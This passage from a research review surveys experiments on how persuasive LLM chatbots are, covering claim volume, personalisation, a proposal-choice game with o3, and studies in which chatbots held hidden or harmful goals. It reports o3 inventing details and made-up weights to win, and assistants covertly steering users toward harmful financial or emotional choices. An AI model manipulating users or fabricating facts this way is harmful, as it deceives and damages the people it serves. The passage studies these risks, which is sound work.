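The debaters wrote replies of 54 words, which took them about a minute and a half. The AI wrote 294 words almost instantly. To see whether this mattered, Hackenburg and colleagues slowed some of the AI persuaders down and shortened their messages to match the debaters'. The AI's lead over the coached debaters disappeared.

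The restriction also cut the number of checkable factual claims from about 37 per conversation to about 12. Participants' ratings of how strong the arguments were and how much they had learned each fell by about 12 points out of 100, while their ratings of how well they felt understood fell by about 7. Across 13 groups of human and AI conversations, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasiveness. Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that the AI's advantage comes largely from the volume of information it provides. They can't say whether each claim persuades people a little, whether more claims make it likelier that one will suit the listener, or whether people just take a long list of arguments as a sign of a strong case.

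The explanation is plausible but incomplete. The restriction changed both length and speed, so it cannot isolate the effect of the claims. Coaching also gave the debaters 1.6 more claims per conversation, an increase of 54%, which implies a total of between four and five. The slowed-down AI made about 12 but did no better than the coached debaters. The debaters must have made up for the difference, perhaps by choosing their points well or by dealing with people more skilfully.

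Lin and colleagues found something similar among voters. Of the 27 strategies their chatbots used, supplying facts was one of the strongest predictors of success. That is only a correlation, but in Canada the researchers also told some randomly chosen chatbots to avoid facts and evidence. This cut the gain in intended votes for Pierre Poilievre from 7.2 points to 2.5. It made no significant difference to intended votes for Mark Carney or to intended votes in Poland, so the importance of facts may depend on the candidate and the electorate.

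Liu and colleagues offer a different explanation for the quiz results, which is that LLMs sound more confident. Claude used words like "completely" and "totally" more often than the human persuaders did, and this statistically accounted for part of its lead. The length of its messages did not when they analyzed both factors together. But DeepSeek used such words even more often than Claude and was less persuasive. In the policy debates, the AI used fewer of them than the humans and still won. Confidence may be more useful when people are choosing between two answers than when they are evaluating a policy.

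Neither explanation clearly accounts for the donations. Earlier work by Hackenburg's group found that conversations dense with information changed attitudes but were less effective at producing political action. In the charity experiment, participants rated Claude above the canvassers on all seven persuasive techniques the researchers asked about. The differences were largest for two psychological techniques, helping people form a definite plan to give and building up from smaller commitments to larger ones. These ratings may be weak evidence, since people who feel convinced tend to rate everything about a conversation highly.

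### An average of no difference

*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) found no detectable overall difference in persuasiveness between LLMs and humans. It pooled 12 comparisons from seven studies with 17,422 participants. The pooled difference was 0.02 in favour of the LLMs, measured by Hedges' *g*, which is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the typical spread of individual scores. Researchers conventionally call 0.2 a small effect.

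The results behind this average differ widely. Hölbling and colleagues estimate that 76% of the variation between the comparisons comes from real differences between studies and the rest from chance. The seven studies include an earlier version of the quiz experiment, in which Claude's lead works out at nearly 0.4, so other results must have lowered the average.

One likely reason is that some of the models were old. The search for studies ended in May 2025, and some of those included had tested GPT-3. The format probably matters too. Seven of the 12 comparisons used a single fixed message, and in five of those the message was under 200 words. A person can usually spend as long as they like on a short text, while the length limit stops an LLM from adding more material. If LLMs are more persuasive because they produce more material per minute, this format removes their advantage, much as Hackenburg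 and colleagues did when they slowed their LLMs down.

Format cannot fully explain the results, however. The other five comparisons came from live conversations, and the difference between the two formats was not significant when tested alone. Hölbling and colleagues found a large advantage for conversations when they accounted for model, topic and format together, but they warn that 12 results are too few for an analysis with so many factors. In *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) found no clear gain from interaction over a generic message.

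The claim about manipulation depends less on how LLMs compare with humans than on whether they have an effect compared with no persuasion at all. A *g* of zero means that LLMs persuade as well as people do, and people have long persuaded each other to make bad decisions. Even fixed messages have an effect. Across three experiments with 4,829 participants, *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues* (Bai, Voelkel and colleagues, 2025) found that such messages shifted opinions on subjects as divisive as an assault weapons ban.

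### Whether subject knowledge counts against the claim

AIhub reported that LLMs are persuasive because they make so many supporting claims, not because they have mastered psychological manipulation. If so, a model of individual psychology is not enough on its own, because the chatbots also needed to have a lot to say about British policy or Canadian politicians.

These experiments still involved some psychology. The instruction to persuade by giving information was based on an experimental finding about people, so the models started with at least a minimal generic model of people. Restricting the AI to human speed removed its lead over the debaters, but the AI still moved opinions by nearly 10 points, about 70% of its effect without the restriction.

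The claims also didn't have to be true. The total number of claims predicted persuasiveness better than the number of accurate ones, and participants' sense that their partner had lied or made things up was almost unrelated to the share of claims that were false. A chatbot therefore needs a ready supply of statements that sound right to the listener, which depends partly on knowing the subject and partly on knowing what people will believe. David Rand, a senior author of the voter study, added in AIhub's report that accurate claims can mislead by omission. The prosecutor and the "factual" sycophant in the formal models both mislead this way.

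Facts about tax policy or chest pain shouldn't count as "local" knowledge, because they aren't specific to the listener. If "local" covered whatever a successful chatbot turns out to know, no experiment could count against the claim. A stricter test is whether the system had to predict how anyone other than the listener would react. In the quiz, it clearly did not. In the charity experiment, Claude needed facts about what a donation buys, but not a forecast of how other donors or governments would respond. The political conversations are less clear-cut, because arguments about a policy often include predictions about its effects on the country. Those predictions only had to convince the reader, though, whether or not they were accurate.

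The claim should therefore be that persuasion of this kind requires a generic model of people and plenty to say about the subject. A chatbot with nothing to say about a topic would be much less persuasive. This doesn't show that systems without a good model of society are harmless, because LLMs are trained on enormous amounts of text about medicine, money and politics, even if they model consequences poorly.

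### Weeks and months later

Most of the effect wears off. Among American voters, about a third of it remained after a month. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed their participants again, and 2,782 people from the three attitude experiments responded, typically ten months after their conversation. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, too little to distinguish from zero. About four and a half months after the charity experiment, its participants received another £1 to divide. The researchers could not detect that those who had talked with Claude or a canvasser gave any more than the control group.

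Whether the effect lasts matters more for some harms than others. Someone persuaded to sign over their savings the same evening has lost them, even if the argument seems weak a week later. A fading effect does less to explain why someone avoids doctors for a year, unless the conversations continue, and none of these experiments tested continued conversations.

Repetition might weaken a chatbot's influence. In the quiz, Claude's success rate started about 13 points above the human persuaders' and fell by about one point with each question, mainly because people grew more resistant when it argued for wrong answers. After participants had once stayed confident of a right answer despite Claude's arguments against it, they followed its advice 60.5% of the time, down from 72.6%. However, quiz takers could often recognise a wrong answer for themselves, whereas Martin, the man with chest pain, has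 no such check on what the chatbot tells him about his heart. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, which describes an experiment on economic misconceptions, reports that models are also less persuasive when people perceive them as politically biased.

The experiments also supplied attention that a persuader normally has to win. Participants were online workers, whom Hackenburg and colleagues paid about £12 an hour. They could leave after two exchanges, but most stayed much longer. Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that this level of attention would be difficult to reproduce elsewhere. That is a serious problem for anyone trying to sway voters who aren't interested in talking, but less of a problem for a chatbot whose users start the conversation themselves and come back the next day.

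The persuaders in these experiments were strangers, and Hackenburg and colleagues note that people may respond differently to someone they already know and trust. A companion chatbot might gain some of that trust and become more persuasive, or its user might learn to ignore it. The stakes were also very low. Participants risked a changed opinion, a small amount of quiz earnings or part of a £1 bonus, so they had little reason to resist as hard as they might if a chatbot tried to get their pension savings.

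## Experiments on what knowledge of the particular person adds

A chatbot that someone uses every day can have far more information about that person than the persuaders in those experiments did. Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang note in *Personalized to Persuade* (2026) that ChatGPT and Claude store information about users' backgrounds and adapt their answers to it. Martin's chatbot, for example, has the information that his wife died after a late diagnosis. If a chatbot needs details like that to change someone's mind, harmful manipulation requires a model of the particular person, and people could protect themselves by withholding such details. Withholding them won't help much if a generic model of people accounts for most of the chatbot's persuasive effect.

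Worry about personalisation, which means fitting a message to data about its recipient, spread after claims that the consultancy Cambridge Analytica had "microtargeted" voters before the 2016 Brexit referendum and that year's US presidential election. LLMs revived the worry because they can write a different message for every recipient at almost no cost.

### A gain of less than half a point

*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) reports the largest experiments on the question, which tested 19 LLMs on 707 political issues with 76,977 adults in the UK. As in the debate experiments, participants rated their agreement with a position from 0 to 100 before and after a model tried to persuade them, in conversations that lasted nine minutes on average. The researchers gave only some of the models information about the participant,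 so they could measure what the information added.

The simplest of the three methods tested was to put the participant's initial rating, and their own explanation of it, into the model's instructions. The second was to train the model on past conversations along with data about the people in them, including nine facts such as age, gender, ideology and party. The third used the same data to train a separate model that chose between possible replies.

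On average, personal information made the models 0.43 points more persuasive. Without it, they moved opinions by 8.5 points, so the gain was about 5%. No method added more than one point in any of the experiments. Other changes to the models had larger effects.

| Change | Gain in persuasion (points) |
|---|---|
| Giving the model personal information | 0.4 |
| Using ten times as much computation in the initial training | 1.6 |
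| Telling the model to provide information, not just to be persuasive | 2.3 |
| Training a second model to choose the most persuasive reply (open models) | 2.3 |
| Replacing the August 2024 version of GPT-4o with that of March 2025 | 3.5 |

The last two rows are examples of post-training, the training a model receives after it has learned to predict text. The two versions of GPT-4o were probably about the same size and differed in their post-training, which OpenAI has not disclosed.

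The second model in the fourth row is close to a pure person-level model. Hackenburg and colleagues trained it on 56,283 conversations to predict how much a reply would change the participant's mind. At each turn, the persuading model drafted at least 12 replies, and the system sent the one with the largest predicted effect. This made a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, but the average gain for commercial models was only 0.6 points. The second model based its predictions on how thousands of other people had reacted and on the conversation so far. It may have partly learned that people respond to information, since it also favoured replies with more factual claims.

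Hackenburg and colleagues also tested two strategies that depend on understanding the listener. Moral reframing presents a position in terms of the listener's own moral values, and deep canvassing asks about the listener's experiences and takes an interest in the answers. Telling the model to use either strategy worked less well than simply telling it to be as persuasive as possible. The researchers caution that LLMs may be bad at these strategies, or that people may not believe in a machine's empathy, so the result doesn't show that the strategies fail when humans use them.

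Personalisation can help only if different people respond best to different messages. Suppose that half of an audience would move 10 points after an economic argument and 8 after a moral one, and the other half the reverse. Giving everyone the economic argument moves them 9 points on average. Giving each person the more effective argument moves them 10, so perfect knowledge of the audience adds one point. If the system guesses right only three times in four, the gain falls to half a point, and if it always guesses wrong, it does one point worse than giving everyone the same argument. Hackenburg and colleagues take their small gain as support for theories that people respond to a given message in much the same way.

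### Why other experiments disagree

*Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg, 2026) describes the earlier evidence as mixed. In several studies, including one by Sandra Matz and colleagues in 2024, people rated personalised messages from LLMs as more persuasive than generic ones. In others, including one by Hackenburg and Helen Margetts, personalisation made no difference. Some of the disagreement may come from what researchers measured, because people can find a message convincing without acting on it. In two experiments of their own, Caffier and colleagues found only moderate correlations (0.34 and 0.38) between how persuasive people found a charity's appeal and how much they gave.

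Those experiments, with 658 and 642 Americans, also tested what happens when the personal information is wrong. Each participant saw six social media posts from cancer charities and could divide a ten-cent bonus between the charities and themselves. GPT-4.5 wrote half of the posts and people wrote the other half. Some were generic, and some were written for a group defined by age, gender, politics and religiosity. Each participant saw posts written for their own group and posts written for the wrong one. For example, an older, religious, right-wing man also saw appeals written for a young, secular, left-wing woman.

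In the first experiment, wrongly personalised posts raised less money, while correctly personalised posts had no significant advantage over generic ones. In the second, correctly personalised posts received 13.7% of the bonus on average, compared with 11.1% for generic posts and 11.0% for wrongly personalised ones, a gain of about a quarter of a cent. Caffier and colleagues conclude that mismatched personalisation backfires, but in the second experiment it backfired only in people's reactions to the posts, not in their donations.

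They suggest that personalisation worked better in the second experiment because the human writers were now addressing people like themselves. That is plausible, since GPT-4.5's posts were the same in both experiments. But the benefit of personalisation did not differ significantly between human and AI posts, so the donations don't show that the human writers caused the improvement.

Results may also differ because the quality of the generic message varies. On a scale of 1 to 7, participants in the second experiment rated the persuasiveness of GPT-4.5's generic posts at 4.94, its correctly personalised posts at 4.93 and its wrongly personalised posts at 4.55. When the generic message is already good, personalising it may add little, and personalising it wrongly may make it less persuasive.

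A fair test also has to compare the same persuader with and without the information. In a randomised trial by Salvi and colleagues, GPT-4 with personal information was more persuasive than humans on a wide range of political topics. This comparison can't separate the benefit of the information from any advantage GPT-4 has over humans without it. According to Yazan and colleagues, the trial also found that personalisation worked on weak and moderate opinions but not on strongly held ones.

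They describe a similar problem in the election experiments by Lin and colleagues. Personalisation appeared to be the most effective strategy when Lin and colleagues looked back at which strategies were associated with success. But when they ran a further experiment with a control group whose chatbots did not personalise, they found no significant difference.

Jacob Teeny and Sandra Matz have argued that many of these studies use the wrong information. In their view, people who don't care much about their age or party have no reason to prefer a message tailored to those traits, so a persuader would do better to use personality or moral values. The *Science* experiments don't rule this out, because they gave the models demographics and participants' explanations of their opinions, but not personality profiles.

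Yazan and colleagues tested a shallower kind of tailoring. They asked 407 people to decide on a budget for an invented city that was planning an automatic flood barrier. Experts recommended setting money aside for risks, and an assistant running on GPT-5.4 then argued against that recommendation. For some participants, the assistant said it would explain things in terms of their work, studies or hobbies, and used matching analogies. For some, it was also warm, with praise and emojis.

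The plain assistant, which used neither tailoring nor warmth, was the most persuasive. Adding either one made the assistant less persuasive, and adding both left it about as persuasive as the plain version. Explaining a flood barrier to a cook by comparing it to a kitchen may not make it any clearer. In every version, most of the people who had approved the experts' budget rejected it after talking to the assistant. They may have been easy to sway because none of them could have had an opinion about Harborview beforehand, but the result shows that a chatbot can turn people against expert advice without knowing anything about them in advance.

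All these experiments measure the effect of information that the chatbot receives before the conversation starts, but people also reveal things as they talk. Someone who says that a carbon tax would ruin her business has given even a "generic" chatbot the information most useful for persuading her. In the *Science* experiments, a conversation with GPT-4o moved people 2.9 points further than a 200-word message from the same model, and the difference for GPT-4.5 was 3.6 points. Some of this may come from answering people's actual objections, and some from having more room for arguments. The small gain from personalisation, 0.43 points, therefore suggests that a file on the person adds little to what a few minutes of talking already provide. The full effect of knowing the person could be larger.

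### A game of finding out what someone wants

In Harborview, the assistant used the same arguments for everyone, so knowledge of the person could only affect the wording. Such knowledge should be more useful when it can guide the choice of which facts to mention or leave out. Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2026) built a game around this choice in *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind*.

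Theory of mind is the ability to attribute beliefs and wishes to others. Psychologists often test it with a story in which Sally puts a marble in a basket and somebody moves it to a box while she isn't looking. They then ask where Sally will look for it. An LLM can answer correctly without representing what Sally believes if it has picked up the rule that people look for things where they last saw them. Changing someone's mind may take more than such a rule, because the persuader has to find out what that person believes and wants and then plan what to tell them. Moore and colleagues call this planning theory of mind.

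In their game, a persuader and a target discuss three proposals on a subject such as ocean energy or school lunches. Each proposal raises, lowers or doesn't affect each of the same three things, which makes nine facts. The target likes, dislikes or doesn't care about each thing, and chooses the proposal whose effects best suit those preferences overall. The persuader wants a particular proposal to win and knows all nine facts, while the target knows only five.

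The table shows an invented game with the same structure. The target likes savings, student choice and animal welfare, so each increase counts as +1 and each decrease as −1. Asterisks mark facts the target doesn't know at the start.

| Proposal | Savings | Student choice | Animal welfare | Total at the start | Total after two well-chosen facts | Total with all the facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
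| A | up* | no effect | no effect | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| B | up* | up* | no effect | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| C | down* | no effect | up | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The persuader wants the rational target built by Moore and colleagues to choose A, but the target initially prefers C. If the persuader reveals both that A saves money and that C costs money, the target switches to A. Either fact alone only produces a tie, and the target keeps its first choice in a tie. If the persuader reveals everything, the target chooses B. So the persuader has to reveal those two facts and withhold two others.

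Which facts will persuade a target depends on what the target wants. If this target wanted the school to spend more on lunches, the same two facts would lower A's total to −1 and raise C's to 2. A persuader that hasn't asked what the target wants can't know which of these targets it is facing.

Disclosing facts at random rarely works. A persuader that picks a fact at random six times, with repeats allowed, has a 22% chance of avoiding both harmful facts. If it avoids them, it has a 34% chance of including both useful ones. Its overall success rate is therefore 7.5%, and any other number of picks gives a lower rate.

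Moore and colleagues ran the game in two conditions. In the "revealed" condition, the persuader could see what the target knew and wanted, and could win with a single message. In the "hidden" condition, the persuader had to find this out by asking. The AI persuader was o3, a model OpenAI released in April 2025 that reasons in writing before it answers.

The researchers also used three kinds of target. The first was a simple bot that always chose the proposal with the best total. It treated every claim about the proposals as true and answered questions truthfully, but it volunteered no information and did not respond to rhetoric. The second was people to whom the researchers assigned wishes and offered a $1 bonus for choosing the proposal that was actually best for those wishes. The third was people with their own wishes, which the researchers estimated from a survey.

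| Target | Condition | o3's success rate | Human persuaders' success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational bot | Hidden | 6% | 29% |
| Rational bot | Revealed | 65% | 22% |
| People playing a role | Hidden | 51% (43 games) | 34% (44 games) |
| People playing a role | Revealed | 66% (35 games) | 35% (62 games) |
| People with their own wishes | Hidden | 43% (23 games) | 37% (57 games) |
| People with their own wishes | Revealed | 94% (18 games) | 54% (48 games) |

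The rates against the bot come from about 200 games each. The human results against the bot come from an earlier study, *Do Large Language Models Have a Planning Theory of Mind?* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2025), which tested o3's predecessor, o1-preview. That model won 78% of the revealed games but did not do significantly better than chance in the hidden ones. The newer o3 still had this problem.

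### Why o3 lost to the bot and won over people

In the hidden condition, humans playing against the bot asked about six questions per game and revealed two or three facts. o3 asked fewer questions, revealed more than five facts, and won about as often as a persuader who discloses at random. In one game about AI policy, o3 spent three messages praising its proposal for speeding up development and raising public trust. It then asked how the bot felt about these effects, and the bot replied that it disliked both. o3 kept arguing that speed was good for the bot. Later it made up weights for each effect and presented a calculation in which its proposal won, but the bot's choice did not change.

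In one hidden game, a human player first asked the bot which proposal it was choosing and what it liked and disliked. The player then won by comparing two of the proposals on just two points.

o3 asked even fewer questions when its targets were people. In the role-playing games with hidden wishes, it asked fewer than one question every two games and still won half of them. Moore and colleagues calculated how the rational bot would have responded to the same facts, and found that o3 would have won only 2% of those games. The human persuaders would also have won only 2%, although they had beaten the bot much more often when they actually played against it. It seems that people can plan around someone's beliefs when nothing else works, but usually don't.

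Moore and colleagues offer several reasons why people were easier to win over than the bot. People volunteer information. One target told o3 that the health of the oceans mattered most to her, and o3 replied that its proposal was therefore the best choice for her. This was in the revealed condition, where o3 had already seen her survey answers, but what she said would have been just as useful without them. People may also go along with a persuader when two proposals look equally good to them, whereas the bot stuck with its first choice. And arguments can change how much people care about something, which was impossible with the bot.

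o3 also told people things that weren't in the game. The rules said only whether a proposal would raise or lower something, but o3 described turbines that turned slowly enough to spare the fish and a 2% royalty for local towns. It told one target that reefs around the turbines would raise biodiversity by more than 20%. The bot would have ignored all this, but a person could easily take it for evidence. The number of official facts that a persuader disclosed did not predict success with people, and in the role-playing games longer messages went with less success once the analysis allowed for who was persuading. Neither measure captures how convincing the invented details were.

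After persuasion, the role-playing targets always made a choice at least as good for their assigned wishes as the bot would have made, and in 19% of cases they made a better one. In the invented game above, a target who moves from C to A also gains a point, but she would have gained two if the persuader had told her about B. The selective disclosure keeps her from the best option even though the conversation helps her overall, so she could easily come away grateful.

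### How much the experiments prove

Moore and colleagues conclude that o3 shows no evidence of planning theory of mind but can persuade people without it. The first conclusion depends on the hidden games against the bot, which o3 may have lost because of other weaknesses. The researchers mention trouble with planning several steps ahead, keeping track of what it had learned, and dealing with a partner who hardly cooperates. o3 may also have a reasonable idea of how wishes lead to choices but fail to ask about the bot's wishes. Its success in the revealed games supports this, because there it was far better than humans at working out which facts would change the bot's choice.

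Software errors are a less likely explanation. The bot used another LLM, GPT-4o, to recognise when a persuader had disclosed a fact. A person checked 74 messages and found that GPT-4o had missed 8 of the 34 that contained a disclosure. Mistakes like these would have hurt o3 in both conditions, yet it won 65% of the revealed games.

Seeing the target's wishes did not help the human players. They won 29% of games when the wishes were hidden and 22% when they were revealed, even though a single message was then enough to win. Some people won every game they played and others won none. Since many adults failed even when they could see the target's wishes, the task measures more than their understanding of other minds.

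The researchers planned 200 games per condition with human targets, reduced this to 100 because too many participants dropped out, and ended up with between 18 and 62 after exclusions. They excluded a game if the target's choice before the conversation didn't match the wishes the target was supposed to have. This removed half of the completed games in the experiment with assigned wishes and about 60% in the one with people's own wishes, including 65 of the 83 games in which o3 could see those wishes. When the wishes were people's own, a mismatch may only mean that a short survey had measured the person's wishes inaccurately.

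These exclusions affect the result that bears most directly on knowledge of the particular person. In games with people's own wishes, o3's success rate rose from 43% (10 of 23 games) when it could not see those wishes to 94% (17 of 18) when it could. The gain is large, but the samples are small, and the difference was no longer significant when Moore and colleagues put the excluded games back in. In the role-playing games, the rise from 51% to 66% was not significant with or without the excluded games. So the only firm evidence that o3 benefited from seeing its target's wishes comes from the bot, which was built so that o3 could succeed only by using them.

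o3's lead over human persuaders is more secure. In the revealed condition, it was significant in both experiments with people, with or without the excluded games, although with people's own wishes it narrowly lost significance after a correction for multiple tests on the smaller set. In the hidden condition, o3's lead was not significant on the original analysis. With the excluded games restored, it became significant for people with their own wishes and survived the correction.

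Moore and colleagues also did not measure how often targets would have changed their minds without any persuasion. They compared success with the 7.5% that random disclosure achieves against the bot. But people can switch for any reason, and someone who picks one of three proposals at random will pick the persuader's a third of the time. In three of the four comparisons with people, human persuaders did barely better than that, succeeding between 34% and 37% of the time. The researchers also told targets to listen to the other player to help them choose, which is unlike most real attempts at manipulation but perhaps closer to asking a chatbot for advice.

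The second half of the conclusion, that persuading people doesn't require this kind of planning, is better supported because it doesn't depend on o3 being unable to plan. In the hidden games with people, o3 asked almost no questions and still won about half the time, even though it would hardly ever have persuaded a listener who responded only to well-chosen facts. A newer model might ask better questions and beat the bot, but that improvement wouldn't show that persuading people requires the ability.

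### What a chatbot needs to know about Martin

In these experiments, AI systems mostly used knowledge of people in general rather than of the particular person. The model that chose between replies had learned from thousands of other people's reactions, and it increased the persuasiveness of open models more than any information about the participant did. o3 persuaded people by arguing confidently and giving plausible details, without first finding out what they wanted. Knowledge of the particular person has a clear effect when the listener responds only to facts that suit its wishes, but few people are like that.

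This makes manipulation easier than it would be if a chatbot had to study its victim first. But the experiments tested only whether a chatbot could move a person at all towards positions it had been given. They don't show that a generic approach would be enough to get a particular person to do something he has strong reasons not to do. A wary listener who says little may be as hard to persuade as the bot was, and a persuader that doesn't ask questions will probably fail with such a person.

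Martin isn't wary, and he mentions his wife and his distrust of doctors without being asked. The chatbot doesn't have to draw this out of him or plan how to use it, because a reply that picks up on what he has just said will fit him. This is person-specific knowledge, but the kind that takes the least effort to get and use. The experiments can't show how much it contributes, because even their "generic" chatbots could use it.

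A small average effect may also hide large effects on a few people, who matter most. If personal information moved one person in a hundred by 43 points and nobody else, the average gain would be 0.43 points, which is what Hackenburg and colleagues found. Nothing in their results suggests that this happened. But none of these experiments told a chatbot about a person's grief or fears, and a person's politics, hobbies or views on school lunches are poor substitutes. The finding that personal information adds little applies to the kinds of information and decisions that researchers could ethically test.

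## Experiments in which the chatbot has a hidden or harmful aim

In most of the experiments so far, the chatbot argued for one side of a question that reasonable people disagree about, so changing someone's mind did them no obvious harm. Other studies come closer to manipulation. Several research groups have since given chatbots a goal to hide from the user, in some cases one that works against the user's interests, and others have tested AI in the role of a fraudster.

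### Hidden goals in politics, money and health

The largest of these studies comes from Google DeepMind, which develops the Gemini models. Akbulut and colleagues ran nine experiments on public policy, finance and health with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. Participants rated their view of a topic from 0 to 100, learned more about the topic and rated their view again.

About a third of the participants learned about the topic by talking to Gemini 3 Pro, which had a covert goal, such as getting them to put more money into one of two investment funds. It was instructed not to deceive anyone or invent facts. Another third talked to the same model with explicit instructions to use manipulative tactics, including appeals to fear and guilt, false promises and false urgency. The control group read cards that also favoured one side.

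Akbulut and colleagues then asked participants for two commitments. One cost nothing, such as signing a petition or asking to speak to an adviser. The other involved a bonus of up to £3, which participants could donate to a campaign group, stake on their investment plan or exchange for a trial of a food supplement. The investment funds, campaign groups and supplements were fictitious.

The table shows the percentage of participants with each outcome. "Strengthened view" covers people who started neutral or on the favoured side and moved at least half the remaining distance towards it. "Changed sides" covers those who started on the other side. An asterisk marks a statistically significant difference from the cards.

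| Domain | Outcome | Cards | Hidden goal | Hidden goal and manipulative tactics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy | Strengthened view | 47% | 55%* | 56%* |
| Policy | Changed sides | 31% | 46%* | 49%* |
| Policy | Signed petition | 34% | 39%* | 40%* |
| Policy | Donated | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| Finance | Strengthened view | 17% | 42%* | 49%* |
| Finance | Changed sides | 35% | 62%* | 65%* |
| Finance | Asked for adviser | 17% | 19% | 20% |
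| Finance | Staked bonus | 52% | 60%* | 62%* |
| Health | Strengthened view | 58% | 50%* | 59% |
| Health | Changed sides | 46% | 41% | 55%* |
| Health | Asked for adviser | 20% | 21% | 21% |
| Health | Paid for trial | 10% | 10% | 11% |

The model had its largest effects in finance. With manipulative tactics, it multiplied the odds that someone would switch to the other fund by 3.4, compared with 2.1 for changing sides on a policy and 1.4 for changing supplements. Its effects on behaviour were smaller. The odds of staking the bonus rose by about half, and neither version of the model significantly affected donations or payments for supplements.

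In *Protecting people from harmful manipulation*, Google DeepMind's announcement of the results, King (2026) describes the AI as least effective in health. That is true relative to the cards, but the health cards were unusually persuasive. They were reviews by other users, whereas the finance cards summarised analysts' opinions. With manipulative tactics, the model got slightly more people to change sides in health (55%) than in policy (49%). Akbulut and colleagues acknowledge that the cards may explain part of the difference between domains. They also suggest that safety training made the model duller on health, since participants found it more repetitive and less knowledgeable there.

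The goals were not always harmful either. Some participants talked to a model that promoted the safer fund, and each supplement had advantages and drawbacks. The experiment therefore tests whether a chatbot with a hidden goal can influence people's choices, but does not show whether it can lead them to choose something clearly bad for them.

To have these effects, the model needed information about the funds, policies or supplements, as well as whatever participants told it. Akbulut and colleagues leave the study of highly personalised manipulation to future work. Some policy arguments were about society, such as whether cash payments to Indian farmers would reduce corruption. But the model only had to convince the participant, as in the political experiments described earlier.

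### Choices with one good option

In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025), 233 participants considered hypothetical situations that called for either a financial or an emotional decision, such as what to buy or how to handle a conflict. Each situation had four options, one good and three harmful. The harmful options included buying products that didn't exist and coping through self-blame.

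Participants rated the options, discussed them with an AI assistant and rated them again. A neutral assistant tried to help them. A manipulative one had a hidden incentive to promote a harmful option, and a third version had the same incentive and a set of established psychological tactics, such as charm and guilt trips.

| Assistant | Switched to a harmful option (emotional) | Switched to the good option (emotional) | Switched to the good option (financial) |
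|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 12.8% | 28.2% | 31.7% |
| Hidden incentive | 42.3% | 11.7% | 5.3% |
| Hidden incentive and tactics | 41.5% | 13.0% | 4.4% |

In the financial situations, about 60% of decisions shifted to a harmful option with either manipulative assistant. For the neutral assistant, Sabour and colleagues report 35.8% in their abstract but 28.3% in their results, both much lower. Even at 28.3%, many people made worse choices after talking to an assistant meant to help them.

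Most participants did not see the manipulative assistants as hostile. Of those who discussed purchases with the assistant that had only a hidden incentive, 86.8% found it helpful, compared with 97.5% for the neutral assistant. In the emotional situations, the percentages were almost equal, at 86.4% and 87.1% respectively.

This is better evidence of harmful manipulation than the Google DeepMind study, because the assistant pushed people towards options the researchers had classified as harmful. The assistant did not have to predict how a market or an institution would react. A conflict with a friend involves a third person, but the friend was hypothetical and the advice only had to sound right to the participant. However, it is much easier to accept bad advice about an imaginary conflict than to act on it when a real friendship is at risk.

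### Manipulative tactics add little

In both studies, a hidden goal had most of its effect without instructions about psychology. Sabour and colleagues found no significant difference in harmful choices between an assistant with only a hidden incentive and one that also used psychological tactics. The tactics may have made the ulterior motive easier to notice. In the financial situations, 28.9% of participants mentioned signs of one when the assistant used the tactics, compared with 13.2% when it had only the incentive.

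Akbulut and colleagues used another language model to look for manipulative tactics in the policy conversations. It found them in 8.8% of Gemini's replies when Gemini had only a covert goal and in 30.3% when it was instructed to manipulate. Yet participants' beliefs and commitments did not differ significantly between the two groups. Across all three domains, the instructions to manipulate made a significant difference in three of twelve comparisons, one in finance and two in health.

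Conversations that contained appeals to fear or guilt were less likely to change beliefs, while those that disparaged other groups or cast doubt on people and institutions around the user were more likely to. None of the tactics was significantly associated with commitments. These are correlations, so the chatbot may have appealed to fear when someone was already resisting. On a set of examples chosen to be hard, the language model used to detect the tactics matched human raters' labels only 57% of the time, and such errors could hide a real relationship between tactics and success.

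Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Puppet Master*, found a similar disconnect. Their 1,035 participants in the US and UK asked GPT-4o for advice on everyday problems such as loneliness, investing and overwork. For some participants, the model had a harmful hidden incentive, such as making them emotionally dependent on it or getting them to spend more money. For others, it had a beneficial incentive or none. The researchers also varied whether the model had a profile of the participant.

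Shen and colleagues then scored the transcripts using several existing tests for manipulative or unethical language. Only one score, a general rating of persuasiveness, correlated significantly with how far people's beliefs moved, and that correlation was only 0.14, where 1 would be perfect.

These results suggest that a system can influence people without much skill in psychological tactics. They also make it harder to say how much of the influence was manipulation. A financial adviser who recommends a fund because it pays him a commission may not frighten or flatter the client, but simply present the fund's advantages well and let the client assume that his advice is impartial. A chatbot with a covert goal can do the same. Akbulut and colleagues call their measure of success "persuasive efficacy" because it can't separate the effects of good arguments from those of manipulative ones. Under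 El-Sayed and colleagues' definition of manipulation, a one-sided list of true facts is a borderline case.

### How well models predict a change of mind

Shen and colleagues also tested how accurately LLMs model individual people. They gave four LLMs the transcript of a conversation, the belief in question and the participant's initial rating of it, and asked them to predict the final rating. The predicted and actual changes had a correlation of 0.38 to 0.46, so the predictions accounted for roughly 15% to 21% of the variation in how much ratings changed. The predicted ratings were off by an average of about 15 points out of 100.

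Part of this modest success may have little to do with reading the conversation. People who start near the top of a scale have more room to fall than to rise. A program that always predicted a final score of 60 would therefore predict a fall for people who started above 60 and a rise for those who started below it, and would often be right about the direction.

Adding the participant's demographics and personality scores raised DeepSeek-V3.1's correlation from 0.38 to 0.42 but made almost no difference to the other models. GPT-4o predicted too small an average shift in people's beliefs, while Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.1 70B predicted too large a one. These results only partly support Shen and colleagues' own conclusion that models systematically underestimate the shift.

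The four models are now old, and newer ones may predict better. A chatbot can have an effect on average without predicting which users it will sway, but it would need better predictions to pick out the most susceptible person in advance or to stop before that person became suspicious.

### Differences between countries

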